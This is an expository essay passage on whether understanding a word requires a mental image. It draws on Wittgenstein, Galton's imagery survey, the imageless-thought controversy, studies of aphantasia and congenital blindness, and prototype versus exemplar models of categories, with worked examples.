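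Kripke goes further towards step 2 than Mill does. He thinks that terms for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", resemble proper names more than people had realised. But each names a kind of thing in the world, and its surface appearance may be a poor guide to it. Botanists class the flat green "leaves" of butcher's broom as stems, and the spines of a cactus as modified leaves. If "leaf" works as Kripke says "tiger" does, a picture of something flat and green would lead us to misclassify both.

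### Predicates without pictures

Most work on meaning in linguistics now uses referential semantics, which assigns each word a contribution to the truth of sentences. Its treatment of predicates comes from Frege, who regarded a concept as a function that takes an object and returns "true" or "false". The table shows two such functions for a world of only four objects.

| Thing | "is a leaf" | "is yellow" |
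|---|---|---|
| Oak leaf | true | false |
| Ginkgo leaf | true | true |
| Feather | false | false |
| Lemon | false | true |

"The ginkgo leaf is yellow" is true because the second function returns "true" for the ginkgo leaf. "Every leaf is yellow" is true if nothing has "true" in the first column and "false" in the second. The oak leaf does, so the sentence is false. "Not" reverses the result, so "Not every leaf is yellow" is true. Number words work in a similar way. "Five apples are red" is true if at least five things get "true" for both "is an apple" and "is red". Anyone can work this out from the table without picturing a leaf.

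The columns alone don't fully determine meaning. One October afternoon, all the leaves in a small garden might be yellow and everything yellow might be a leaf. The two columns for that garden would be identical, but "leaf" and "yellow" would still differ in meaning. Semanticists usually handle this with a function that gives a word's column for every possible situation, including the same garden in June.

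Every word now has some object assigned to it, so this may just be step 2 with better mathematics. Wittgenstein would have been suspicious. He says that "Every word in language signifies something" is uninformative until we explain what distinction we want to make. It is like saying that all tools modify something, which would force us to claim that a ruler modifies our knowledge of a thing's length. Describing words in the same way doesn't make their uses any more alike.

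The semanticist can fairly answer that the theory assigns different kinds of object to different kinds of word. A name is assigned a thing, a predicate a function from things to truth values, and "not" a function that reverses truth values. This is consistent with Frege's point that a sentence can't be a list of names. The theory also explains how a person can work out when a new sentence would be true from its words and their order, which the slogan about use leaves unexplained.

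So Wittgenstein's argument is effective against the move from step 1 to step 2, and step 2 was the reason for supplying a general leaf. But the argument does not refute theories that explain meaning by reference. Someone who thinks that "Vesuvius" contributes a mountain can also say that "is a leaf" contributes a function, and then needs no inner object to explain what the predicate means.

Neither the function nor the word's extension is in the girl's head, and the semanticist's table doesn't show how she gets the right answer for a leaf she has never seen before. A blurred image could still be part of what she uses, but the only good reason to believe that now would be evidence about what happens in people when they understand a word.

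## Whether people who understand a word have an image to match

If understanding "leaf" consists in having a mental image of a leaf, nobody can understand the word without one. A single person who does would refute the theory, however common imagery is. Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to establish whether any such person exists, mainly because for a long time they could only ask people about their imagery.

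### Galton's breakfast table

Galton sent out a questionnaire about mental images in November 1879. *On Picturing a Candle* treats it as the first attempt to study imagery with standard instructions. Galton asked respondents to think of that morning's breakfast table and describe the picture that came to mind. He asked whether it was as bright as the real scene, whether all the objects were sharp at once, and whether the colours of the china, the toast and the mustard were natural.

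For *Statistics of Mental Imagery*, Galton (1880) first questioned friends in science, and most of them protested that they had no idea what he meant by mental images. One wrote that he could call his memory of a scene an image only as a figure of speech, because he no more saw it than a man sees the thousand lines of Sophocles that he can recite if pressed. Most people Galton met in general society, however, said their images were distinct and full of colour. He concluded that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation".

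He then ranked the written answers of 100 men, 19 of them Fellows of the Royal Society, from most to least vivid imagery, and compared them with the answers of 172 boys at Charterhouse School. The man in the middle had a fairly clear image, perhaps half to two-thirds as bright as the real table, and the boys' answers were broadly similar. The man ranked last wrote that he recollected the table but did not see it. The man ranked 89th called his image dim and indistinct, then listed split herrings, broiled chickens, bacon, rolls, light-coloured marmalade, and faint green plates with stiff pink flowers. The man ranked 95th said he could not visualise, yet he had drawn people and places from memory weeks after seeing them, correcting the lines by trial and error.

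All of these men seem to have understood the words "herring" and "plate" without trouble. Galton noticed that people who said they had no mental pictures could still give lifelike descriptions of what they had seen. He supposed they relied on other kinds of memory, mostly connected with movement.

Marks (2023), in *Phenomenological Studies of Visual Mental Imagery*, argues that Galton misread his own results, in which perhaps one of the hundred respondents reported no imagery at all. Charles Darwin, who filled in the questionnaire, said some of his images were as distinct as photographs. When the psychologists Brewer and Schommer-Aikins repeated the survey with modern scientists and students, they found nobody who completely lacked visual imagery. Marks adds that close to fifty later works repeated Galton's claim about scientists without checking it.

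Marks is probably right about scientists, but his count of one seems low, because the men in 95th, 96th and 98th place also denied having mental pictures. Galton also warned that some men who said they could not form such pictures had not bothered to reply, so the hundred may include too few of them. The image theory is about everyone who understands words, so an engineer or bishop without images would count against it as much as a Fellow of the Royal Society would.

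Galton's explanation was that readily seeing clear mental pictures gets in the way of "highly generalised and abstract thought". But a year earlier, in the lecture "Generic Images", he had said that artists, who visualise strongly, are outstanding at generalising. He said they could produce forms that showed the characteristic features of a class without copying any individual.

Galton tried to reconcile the two views in *Mental Imagery*, another article of 1880. He describes telling people, "I want to tell you about a boat." A young lady immediately saw a rather large boat pushing off from the shore, full of ladies and gentlemen, with the ladies in white and blue. A man used to philosophising saw nothing definite, because he had deliberately avoided settling on a skiff, a barge, a punt or any other particular boat.

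Galton thought the young lady's habit was fatal to philosophy, but he also thought that philosophers went too far in correcting it and lost their generic images. In his view, the pictures that "boat" could suggest would add up to "a mere blur", so a good mind has no definite image until the speaker narrows the word. Once the speaker narrowed it, say to a four-oared racing boat passing quickly in front of him, Galton expected a blended picture to form, as with his own landau.

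That more or less reconciles the two views, but it leaves the general word "boat" with no definite image in the minds Galton admired most. Defenders of the image theory can point out that the philosopher had to exert himself, which suggests that images of skiffs and punts were ready to appear. Perhaps his understanding consisted in this readiness. This reply resembles Hume's view that the other triangles are present "only in power", and it already replaces having an image with being able to have one. It also doesn't account for the man in last place, who by his own account had no images to hold back.

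### Thoughts without images in Würzburg

To study how people understand language, Oswald Külpe's students at the University of Würzburg gave someone a word or a sentence, waited for the response, and then asked for everything that had passed through the person's mind in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes a 1901 experiment in which Mayer and Orth used four subjects, including themselves. When Mayer heard "metre", he answered "trochee", a metrical foot in poetry. Between the two words he noticed a peculiar conscious event that he couldn't describe further, but that was neither a definite image nor an act of will.

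Such events became more common in the Würzburg reports, and by 1907 Karl Bühler was simply calling them thoughts. He gave his subjects, who often included Külpe, sentences such as "Thinking is so extraordinarily difficult that many prefer to judge", and they reported grasping the point without any image that conveyed it. The Würzburg psychologists never denied that images occur.

Wilhelm Wundt, who had founded experimental psychology in Germany, called these "counterfeit experiments". He objected that the subjects reported their thoughts only after the task was over, when the thoughts had gone, so they might be reconstructing them or following a suggestion.

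Edward Titchener, who had studied with Wundt and ran a laboratory at Cornell University, accepted introspection as a method but thought the Würzburg observers did it badly. He accused them of the "stimulus error", which means describing what an experience represents and not the experience itself. Someone who looks at a table top from one end and reports a rectangle makes this error, because in Titchener's view he experiences the slanted shape that the table projects on his retina. Titchener thought Bühler's subjects made the same error when they reported a thought about judging. His own trained observers did similar tasks and reported no imageless thoughts, only fleeting images and faint bodily feelings such as muscular tension.

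Titchener was an unusually strong visualiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edward B. Titchener* quotes his answer to Berkeley, in which he says he can "quite well get" the triangle that is no triangle and all triangles at once. He saw "a flashy thing" with two or three red angles on a dark green ground, which vanished before he could tell whether the angles joined. He also pictured meaning itself, as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something like plastic.

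Titchener's triangle is weaker evidence against Berkeley than he supposed. He reports that the image went by too quickly for him to inspect it, not that he saw a figure whose angles had no size. Hume had already said that a faint or unsteady impression can seem confused and still be definite. The red and the green also have no special connection with triangles. Titchener himself held that such images carry meaning mainly through their place in a network of other images, so the look of the flash was not what made it mean "triangle". He said much the same of his image of an incoming tide, which could recall an afternoon's walk or stand for the progress of science and was equally sharp in both cases.

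Each laboratory had found what its director expected, and nobody had an independent way to check. Titchener could say that an observer who reported no image had missed a faint one, and the Würzburg side could say that a reported twinge in the neck had only accompanied the thought. The training made this worse, because an observer who had learned to treat every report of a thought's content as an error was unlikely to report an imageless thought even if she had one.

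*A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy* argues that the subjects actually agreed about imageless thought. That may be so, since one person could call a brief, hard-to-describe event a thought and another could call the same event a faint sensation. If so, the psychologists disagreed about how to classify the event, and more reports of the same kind would not have helped.

Russell, in *The Analysis of Mind*, suspected that believers in imageless thinking had assumed there was thinking in cases where habit had made it unnecessary. This may be true of "metre" and "trochee", but it doesn't help the image theory, because someone who gives the right answer out of habit, without any image, still seems to have understood the word. Proof that Titchener was right, and that some image or feeling accompanies every thought, wouldn't have settled the matter either, because the image or feeling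 might do nothing. *Imageless Thought*, an article from the time of the dispute, describes a similar position, in which images and sensations are present in ordinary thinking but the meaning is the important part.

### People who cannot picture things

Aphantasia is the absence of voluntary mental imagery. Researchers usually identify it using the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which Marks, the critic of Galton's survey, devised. It asks people to picture sixteen things, such as details of a friend's face or a rising sun, and to rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as seeing). Totals run from 16 to 80. A common cut-off is 32, an average rating of 2 (vague and dim), so some people below it may have faint images. Estimates of how common aphantasia is vary a little between studies. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* gives about 2 to 5 per cent.

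A questionnaire still relies on introspection, but there are now some outside checks. *Missing images* reports that imagining things makes the pupils contract less in people with aphantasia than in others. Another check uses binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a different pattern to each eye and the person sees first one and then the other. Most people are more likely to see a pattern first if they have just imagined it. In an experiment by Keogh and Pearson, 88 per cent of people who scored below 32 showed no such effect. This is much more evidence than psychologists had in 1907, but it doesn't prove that these people had no images at all, and many people with aphantasia report seeing images in dreams.

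Speed, Geraerds and McRae (2025), in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, tested whether people with aphantasia have difficulty with words for visible things. They find it puzzling that such people don't complain of trouble with speech or reading, if imagery underlies comprehension. They compared 30 people with aphantasia, recruited mainly through social media groups, with 29 people with ordinary imagery. All were native Dutch speakers.

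On each trial the participant saw the name of a thing, then a second word, and pressed a key to say whether the second word named a physical part of the thing. For "bull" and "horns" the answer was yes. Each participant got one of two versions of the task, which differed in the pairs where the answer was no. In the easy version the words in those pairs were unrelated, so anyone could answer correctly by saying yes whenever two words felt connected. In the hard version they were related, like "banana" and "chimpanzee" or "donkey" and "mule", so the participant had to know something about the thing.

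The design comes from earlier work by Solomon and the American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who had argued that people fall back on stored perceptual information in the hard version. If this required voluntary imagery, people with aphantasia should have been slower than everyone else in the hard version.

They weren't, as far as the experiment could tell. Across both groups, participants took about 819 milliseconds to accept a true pair in the easy version and 956 in the hard one. To reject a false pair, they took 854 and 1,054. Neither the overall speed nor the slowing differed reliably between the groups, and accuracy was high in both. (Before the analysis, the researchers had dropped three people with aphantasia and two controls for scoring below 80 per cent.)

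A separate set of people had rated the pairs for perceptual features, such as how large the part is and whether it was in the picture that first came to mind. In the hard version, these ratings helped to predict response times in both groups, and the first-picture rating contributed most. Even people who say they have no mental pictures answered faster about parts that were in other people's first pictures.

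Speed and colleagues take this to show that people with aphantasia reactivate visual information without being aware of it, but the evidence is thin. The perceptual ratings accounted for less than one per cent of the variation in response times, and the parts most people picture first may simply be important ones, such as a bull's horns. The researchers considered whether the ratings reflect some kind of verbal information, but couldn't say what kind. The experiment also had roughly fifteen people in each combination of group and version, so it could have missed a modest difference in speed.

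People with aphantasia know that bulls have horns and sows have snouts. This simpler result is the one that counts against the image theory, and it doesn't depend on any of the above. Thirteen of the participants with aphantasia reported impaired imagery in every sense and only five in vision alone, which makes it less likely that they relied on images of another sense, such as touch. The researchers also point out that few people have felt a shark's fin or a zebra's hoof.

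Earlier studies suggest that imagery makes some tasks easier. Liu and Bartolomeo asked people to imagine pairs of things and compare them, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. People with aphantasia were as accurate as the others but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. People with aphantasia also become less absorbed in stories, react less strongly to frightening stories (though not to frightening pictures), and recall fewer details of their own past.

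Dupont and colleagues found a result closer to a problem with comprehension. People with aphantasia were worse at choosing the word that best fits a context in a longer text. However, choosing the best of several words that make sense is a subtle skill, and a reader has to understand the words before she can compare them. Aphantasia can affect how much someone enjoys a novel and how well she chooses between words, but she still understands a word like "leaf".

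### What people blind from birth know about appearances

People blind from birth have never had the visual experiences that visual images are supposed to come from. A blind girl can learn "leaf" by handling leaves, so a defender of the image theory might say she has an image of how leaves feel. Words for colours, light and ways of seeing are a harder test of the theory. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that sighted people tend to find visual processes irreplaceable in their thinking, but that blind people's ordinary conversation conflicts with this intuition.

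Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar in meaning words were, including "sparkle" and "glimpse". According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, the two groups' judgements were virtually indistinguishable. Landau and Gleitman had earlier found that blind people use "look" and "see" appropriately. In a brain-imaging study, Striem-Amit and colleagues found that blind people's responses to "rainbow" differed from their responses to "rain", which they can hear and feel. Their responses to "rainbow" also differed from their responses to an abstract word such as "freedom", so "rainbow" doesn't seem to be just another abstract word for them.

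Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to rank animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour, but they did not agree perfectly even on size. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both blind and sighted participants ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

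The colour result is puzzling if blind people learn about appearances mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so the groups should have agreed about it most. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people often work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They might infer, for example, that a bat has the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This is a sensible way to reason, and it explains why they can get particular facts wrong, such as the relative size of bears and cows.

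The psychologist Andrew Connolly and colleagues found that most blind participants could accurately name the usual colours of fruit and vegetables, such as yellow for bananas, though a small subset could not. But blind participants did not use colour when they sorted fruit and vegetables into groups.

Locke thought that a man born blind could have no idea of colour, whatever he heard people say about it. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and others found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. Yet the two groups gave similar explanations of why things have their colours, and both expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars. Both groups also made this sort of prediction about invented objects, which is hard to do by repeating remembered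 phrases.

The preregistered 2025 study *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found finer differences between blind and sighted people. When asked to express a word with a silent gesture, blind participants produced fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals and for things people don't handle, but not for things people do handle. They also listed fewer perceptual features of animals.

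Teachers and psychologists have sometimes dismissed blind people's visual vocabulary as "verbalism", the use of words without experience of what they describe. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* argues that sighted people also learn a great deal indirectly, and that people can understand the word "dragon" without ever encountering one. That seems right but incomplete. A blind woman who knows what causes a sparkle, which things sparkle, and how a sparkle differs from a glow knows much more than how the word sounds.

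A person blind from birth doesn't know what it is like to see a sparkle. If that experience is part of the meaning of "sparkle", she understands the word less fully than a sighted person does. But according to the image theory, she would not understand it at all without the image. A sighted person who thinks that cows are bigger than bears is also wrong about how animals look, but we would still say that she knows what "bear" means.

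### Perception without pictures

The best reply to these objections is that concepts are built from perception but need not be mental pictures. Barsalou set out this view in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), and the American philosopher Jesse Prinz developed a related one in *Furnishing the Mind* (2002). Both think Locke was broadly right to build concepts out of what the senses supply, but wrong if he thought the result had to be something the mind looks at.

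On Barsalou's account, the girl in the park acquires her concept roughly like this:

1. When she looks at the oak leaf, cells in her visual system respond to its outline, colour and veins. She attends to some of these and not to others.
2. Her brain stores a record of the activity that goes with what she attended to. The record is partial from the start, and she also stores records of how leaves feel, smell and rustle.
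3. Records from many leaves become connected in an organised system, which Barsalou calls a *simulator*. The simulator is her concept of a leaf.
4. When she later hears "leaf", the simulator partly restores some of this activity in the same perceptual areas. He calls this a *simulation*. It may emphasise the rustle if someone is talking about raking, and the outline if someone is talking about pressing leaves in a book.
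5. She may or may not be aware of the simulation. Barsalou sees "no a priori reason it must be represented consciously", in a passage that Speed and colleagues quote.

An unconscious perceptual record avoids Berkeley's objection because it can leave out what a picture has to show. A group of cells can respond to a line whatever its length or position, and reactivating those cells represents a line without representing any length.

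Prinz calls his version of a concept a *proxytype*. It is a body of perceptually derived information in long-term memory that a person can call into working memory as a proxy for a kind of thing. People call up different parts of it on different occasions, and one part may be a summary of typical features, which psychologists call a prototype. He thinks a proxytype represents leaves because leaves reliably set it off and because the girl acquired it from leaves, not because it resembles them. This somewhat weakens the argument about the green oval, since Prinz doesn't rely on how the oval looks to determine what it applies to.

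The main rival theories hold that the brain translates what it perceives into a separate, language-like code that has nothing visual or tactile about it. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* calls these theories amodal and names Fodor and Pylyshyn among their sources. If Barsalou is right, understanding a word for something visible should engage parts of the brain used for vision. Facts about how things look should affect how quickly people answer questions about them, even when nobody asks them to imagine anything. People without conscious images should still show these effects. People who have never seen should have concepts that differ from other people's, especially where vision is the only direct source.

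There is evidence for each of these. In brain scans, deciding whether a taxi is yellow engages areas that people also use to perceive colour, and sentences about movement engage areas that respond to visible movement. Some visual effects of a word appear within 200 milliseconds, which is early for deliberate picturing. The perceptual ratings predicted the speed of people with aphantasia just as well as they predicted that of the controls. Cabbai and colleagues played evocative sounds, such as a cat's miaow, to people with aphantasia. They could tell which sound a listener was hearing, at better than chance, from activity in the primary visual cortex. The listeners reported no image, and when they were asked to form one, the decoding fell to chance. The differences between blind and sighted people over animals and fruit also fall roughly where the theory predicts.

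Visual activity is less decisive evidence than it may seem, because it might follow from understanding a word without being part of it, much as a mouth may water at the word "lemon". Evidence that disrupting the activity disrupts comprehension would help most, but scans alone can't provide it. Dupont and colleagues found that people with aphantasia showed none of the usual muscle-related response when they read sentences such as "I have a hair on my arm, I pull it out". They presumably understood the sentences, so at least this kind of simulation doesn't seem necessary for comprehension.

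Evidence from blind people makes the brain scans still harder to interpret. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes several studies in which words about large objects, tools or shapes engaged "visual" areas in blind people as well as sighted ones. A person who has never seen can't be replaying visual experience. Either these areas handle shape from any sense, or they do something more abstract than seeing. Either way, their activity in a sighted person is weaker evidence that she is replaying something she once saw.

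Barsalou can say that blind people simulate with touch, hearing and movement. This is plausible for bananas and cups, and the gesture study fits it. It is less plausible for "rainbow" and "glimpse", where blind people seem to depend on language and on reasoning about causes. So the most radical version of the theory, on which understanding is nothing but replayed perception and language contributes little, looks wrong. Barsalou and his colleagues later gave language a larger role in the theory. They hold that associations between words are enough for shallow tasks and that people simulate when a task requires more. This is why the test with bulls and horns had an easy and a hard version.

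So a perceptual basis for many concepts is still an open scientific hypothesis, and a fairly good one for things like leaves. But it differs from the image theory because a simulator is a hidden mechanism, not a conscious image. Wittgenstein contrasted mechanisms of this kind with states of consciousness in the *Blue Book*, and psychologists have to study them through response times and brain scans. The simulator theory also doesn't require the stored material to be a blend. A simulator could hold one averaged leaf, or it could hold an oak leaf, a maple leaf and an ivy leaf separately and call up whichever is most useful.

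## Averages and remembered examples in the psychology of categories

The mind could average examples, as the composite model claims, without forming a conscious picture. If the girl has stored one averaged leaf, or prototype, she calls the ginkgo leaf a leaf because it is close enough to that average. If she has stored the three leaves separately, as what psychologists call exemplars, she calls it a leaf because it resembles them closely enough. She can't tell which is true by examining her own mind. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have tried to find out by teaching people made-up categories and seeing which new things they accept as members.

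### The pattern nobody had seen

In *On the genesis of abstract ideas* (1968), the American psychologists Michael Posner and Steven Keele made central patterns by placing nine dots at random, then made distortions of each pattern by randomly shifting every dot a little. In their best-known experiment, people learned by trial and error to sort twelve distortions into three groups of four. The distortions in each group came from one central pattern, which the learners never saw.

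Posner and Keele then tested these people on old distortions, new distortions and the three central patterns. People sorted the central patterns almost as accurately as the distortions they had practised on, and clearly better than the new ones. Earlier work had shown that people can learn to classify distortions of a prototype they haven't seen, according to the study's abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools. In 1970 Posner and Keele reported that a week's delay hurt performance on the practised distortions more than on the central patterns.

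This looks like the composite model without a conscious picture, but Galton's composites were a different kind of average. Four distortions on one photographic plate would give up to thirty-six faint dots, whereas the central pattern has nine solid ones. To get those nine, you have to match the dots across the patterns and then average the positions of each matched set.

Memory of the four practised distortions, without any average, can also explain the result. A central pattern is fairly close to all four, while a new distortion may be close to one and far from the rest. Someone who had stored only the four separate patterns could therefore find the central pattern more familiar than a new distortion.

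### Chairs blend and furniture does not

Experimenters build a centre into made-up dot patterns, but everyday categories may not have one. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) investigated this in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, using outlines of real objects. They chose sixteen kinds of object from four groups: clothing, vehicles, animals and furniture. For each kind they collected at least a hundred pictures, discarded the unusable ones and picked four of the rest at random, so that they could not favour pictures that looked alike.

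Like Galton, the researchers first had to line up the pictures. They asked 61 students how they imagined each object, and over 90 per cent imagined furniture from the front and vehicles from the side, so the researchers used those views. They then adjusted the pictures to about the same size and traced the outlines.

One experiment measured how well two outlines overlap by dividing the area they share by the area they don't share. If each outline covers 100 squares and they share 80, the ratio is 80/(20 + 20) = 2. If they share only 50, it is 50/(50 + 50) = 0.5. For fifteen of the sixteen kinds, outlines of things of the same kind, such as two shirts, overlapped more on average than outlines of things from the same group but of different kinds, such as a shirt and a shoe.

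In the next experiment, the researchers overlaid two outlines and drew a line midway between them wherever they differed. Twenty students saw 32 averages of two things of the same kind. Another twenty saw 32 averages that mixed two kinds from one group, such as a chair and a bed. The students chose the group each average belonged to from a list of eight and wrote down what they thought the object or objects were.

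| Average of | Right group, out of 32 | Expected by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Two things of the same kind | 27 | 4 |
| Two kinds from the same group | 11 | 4 |

Students also named the exact kind for 25 of the 32 same-kind averages. The score of 11 for the mixed averages is inflated, because students could sometimes recognize one of the two objects. When they could not name either object, they did no better than chance at choosing the group. So an average of two chairs still looks like a chair, but an average of a chair and a bed doesn't look like furniture.

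Narrowing the kind further made almost no difference. Students were about as good at naming an average of two kitchen chairs as an average of a kitchen chair and a living-room chair. Rosch and colleagues call the level of "chair" and "car" the basic level, and suggest that it is the most general level at which a person can form a fairly concrete image of an average member. They had expected "maple" and "oak" to be at this level and "tree" to be above it, but when students listed the attributes of things and the movements people make with them, the results for "tree" were like those for "chair". "Leaf" may well be a basic-level word too, but an average of a ginkgo leaf and a pine needle seems no more likely to be recognizable than an average of a chair and a bed.

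These results measure the difficulty Galton had with "man" and "carriage". They don't show that people store average outlines, because a student could recognise an averaged chair by remembering one particular chair.

### Games, vehicles and fruit

Wittgenstein had already suggested another way for a word such as "furniture" to cover different things. In the *Investigations* he tells the reader to look and see whether all games have something in common, rather than assume that they do. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it can't win or lose. Patience is a card game for one player. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is fun but isn't a contest. He keeps the *Blue Book*'s comparison with a family, adding that relatives may share a build, a nose or a way of walking without all sharing any one of them. He also compares a concept to a thread, which is strong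 because many fibres overlap, although none runs its whole length.

Some philosophers have kept trying to define "game". In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This fits chess, patience and golf well, but not ring-a-ring-a-roses. Even if Suits is right, most people used "game" competently without knowing his definition, so their competence didn't consist in knowing it.

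In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found a way to measure such likenesses. In their simplest case, letters stand for attributes, and a category has four members, AB, BC, CD and DE. Each shares a letter with the next, but AB and DE share nothing, and no letter occurs in all four. Each letter's score is the number of members that have it, so A and E score 1 and B, C and D score 2. A member's family resemblance is the sum of its letters' scores, which is 3 for AB and DE and 4 for BC and CD.

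To score real categories, they took twenty items from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of 400 students got six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then deleted attributes that were clearly false. When students had listed an attribute for some items but missed it for another that clearly had it, the judges added it.

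In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in two categories none did. The shared attribute often didn't distinguish the category from others, as with "you eat it" for fruit. But the items with the most family resemblance were also those other students had rated as the best examples. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Correlation alone can't establish that overlapping attributes cause people to see an item as typical, so Rosch and Mervis also ran experiments with invented categories of letter strings, where they could control the overlap. People learned the strings with more family resemblance more easily, and later identified them faster and rated them as better examples.

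Many of the students remained certain that all vehicles, for example, had a lot in common, even when they could not name an attribute without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis found a likely reason. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, which included the elevator and the wheelbarrow, shared two. If people think of the best examples when they hear the word, the whole category will seem to have a common core. This adds to Wittgenstein's diagnosis by tracing the idea of a common element to the examples that come to mind as well as to the forms of language.

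A family like AB, BC, CD and DE has an average, in which A and E have the value 1/4 and B, C and D have 1/2. But closeness to this average isn't what makes something a member. Suppose someone judges new things by adding up their differences from the average on each attribute. BC differs by 2 and AB by 2.5. A thing with none of the five attributes also differs by 2, so by this measure it would be a better member than AB. Rosch and Mervis's score gives that thing 0, which is more sensible. A person could arrive at such a score from a table of how common each attribute is, or by recalling members one at a time. Rosch and Mervis say they are describing the structure of categories, not how people process them.

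### Two models and one test picture

Flannagan (1986) lists three kinds of theory about what people retain when they learn a category: prototypes, the frequencies of features, and stored instances. In 1978 the American psychologists Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer turned the theory of stored instances into an exact model, the context model, which Robert Nosofsky generalised in the 1980s.

A simple prototype model stores one average for each class. It measures how far a new thing *x* is from each average, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and converts distance *d* into similarity, which shrinks quickly as the distance grows. The probability of putting *x* in class one is

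P(one) = exp(−*d*(*x*, *m*₁)) / [exp(−*d*(*x*, *m*₁)) + exp(−*d*(*x*, *m*₂))].

An exemplar model stores every example and adds up the similarities:

P(one) = *S*₁ / (*S*₁ + *S*₂),

where *S*₁ is the total similarity of *x* to all the stored members of class one, and *S*₂ is its total similarity to those of class two. In Medin and Schaffer's version, the similarity of two things starts at 1, and each feature on which they differ multiplies it by some number below 1. Nosofsky's version uses

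similarity = exp(−*c* × Σ *w*ₖ|*x*ₖ − *a*ₖ|),

where *x*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the values of feature *k* in the new thing and the stored one, *w*ₖ is the attention the person gives to that feature, and *c* is how sharply she tells things apart. If every feature counts equally and we set *c* so that each difference adds 1, the similarity becomes exp(−*d*), where *d* is the number of features that differ. Each difference then multiplies the similarity by about 0.37, so the two versions agree.

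The two classes of five-cell bars that had identical composites show how the models differ. The test picture is 11100, which belongs to class one. The prototype model has the same average for both classes, so it gives a probability of 0.5, and no setting of the weights can change that. The exemplar model makes these comparisons:

| Stored picture | Class | Cells that differ from 11100 | Similarity |
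|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | one | 0 | 1.000 |
| 01110 | one | 2 | 0.135 |
| 00111 | one | 4 | 0.018 |
| 11111 | two | 2 | 0.135 |
| 01110 | two | 2 | 0.135 |
| 00100 | two | 2 | 0.135 |

The similarities add up to 1.154 for class one and 0.406 for class two, so the probability of class one is 1.154/(1.154 + 0.406), or about 0.74.

The model needs the steep drop in similarity as well as separately stored pictures. If similarity were just the number of matching cells, 11100 would again tie, scoring 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 against class one and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 against class two. Adding up plain matches across a class gives the same answer as matching against its average. The exponential lets one very close match outweigh several middling ones, which makes the model sensitive to which cells go dark together.

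But the exemplar model classifies the test picture correctly largely because it has stored that very picture. Without that memory, class one's total falls to 0.154 and its probability to 0.154/(0.154 + 0.406), or about 0.27, so the model puts the picture in the wrong class. A person who had noticed that class one contains bars three cells wide would classify it easily. Flannagan complains that research on categories had largely ignored what learners expect before they start. A learner who expected bars of some fixed width would probably find this rule quickly, but neither model, in this simple form, includes such expectations.

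The exemplar model also reproduces the main result with the dot patterns. In a simplified version, a learner practises with one dot at positions 3, 4, 6 and 7 on a ruler, but never sees it at their centre, 5. With the same exponential rule, the total similarity to the stored positions is 1.44 for the old position 3, 1.01 for the centre, and 0.53 for a new position at 2. This is the order Posner and Keele found, and the model stores no average.

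### Which tasks favour which model

Medin and Schaffer looked for a case in which the two models make opposite predictions. They taught people to sort cards that differed on four features, such as colour and shape, each with two values. Using 1 and 0 for the values, the classes were:

- Class A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Class B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Cards 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature. Most A cards have a 1 there, so 1110 is nearer to A's average. The B cards are evenly split on that feature, so B's average is equally far from both cards. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 should be easier than 1010, or at least no harder, whatever weights a person gives to the features.

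The exemplar model predicts that people will sort the card 1010 correctly more often than 1110, and the prototype model predicts the reverse. The card 1010 differs by one feature from two other A cards and by at least two features from every B card. The card 1110 differs by one feature from only one other A card and from two B cards. With the exponential rule, the exemplar model gives a probability of correct sorting of 0.80 for 1010 and 0.69 for 1110, while the prototype model gives 0.66 for 1010 and 0.70 for 1110. People made fewer mistakes on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts.

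This is good evidence that people use more than a bare average of the features in such a task. But there are only nine cards, people see them over and over, and the classes barely have centres, so memorising the cards is an obvious strategy. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected in 2000 that research on the two models had relied too heavily on this one small design.

Dot-pattern experiments give more support to the prototype model. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* contrasts the two models' predictions about how typicality changes as a pattern gets closer to the centre of its category. If people compare the pattern with one central prototype, similarity should rise steeply. If they compare it with stored exemplars scattered around the centre, similarity should rise only gently, because the pattern gets closer to some exemplars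 and further from others. In dot-pattern tasks with many varied examples, people's acceptance of new patterns has tended to rise steeply, as the prototype model predicts.

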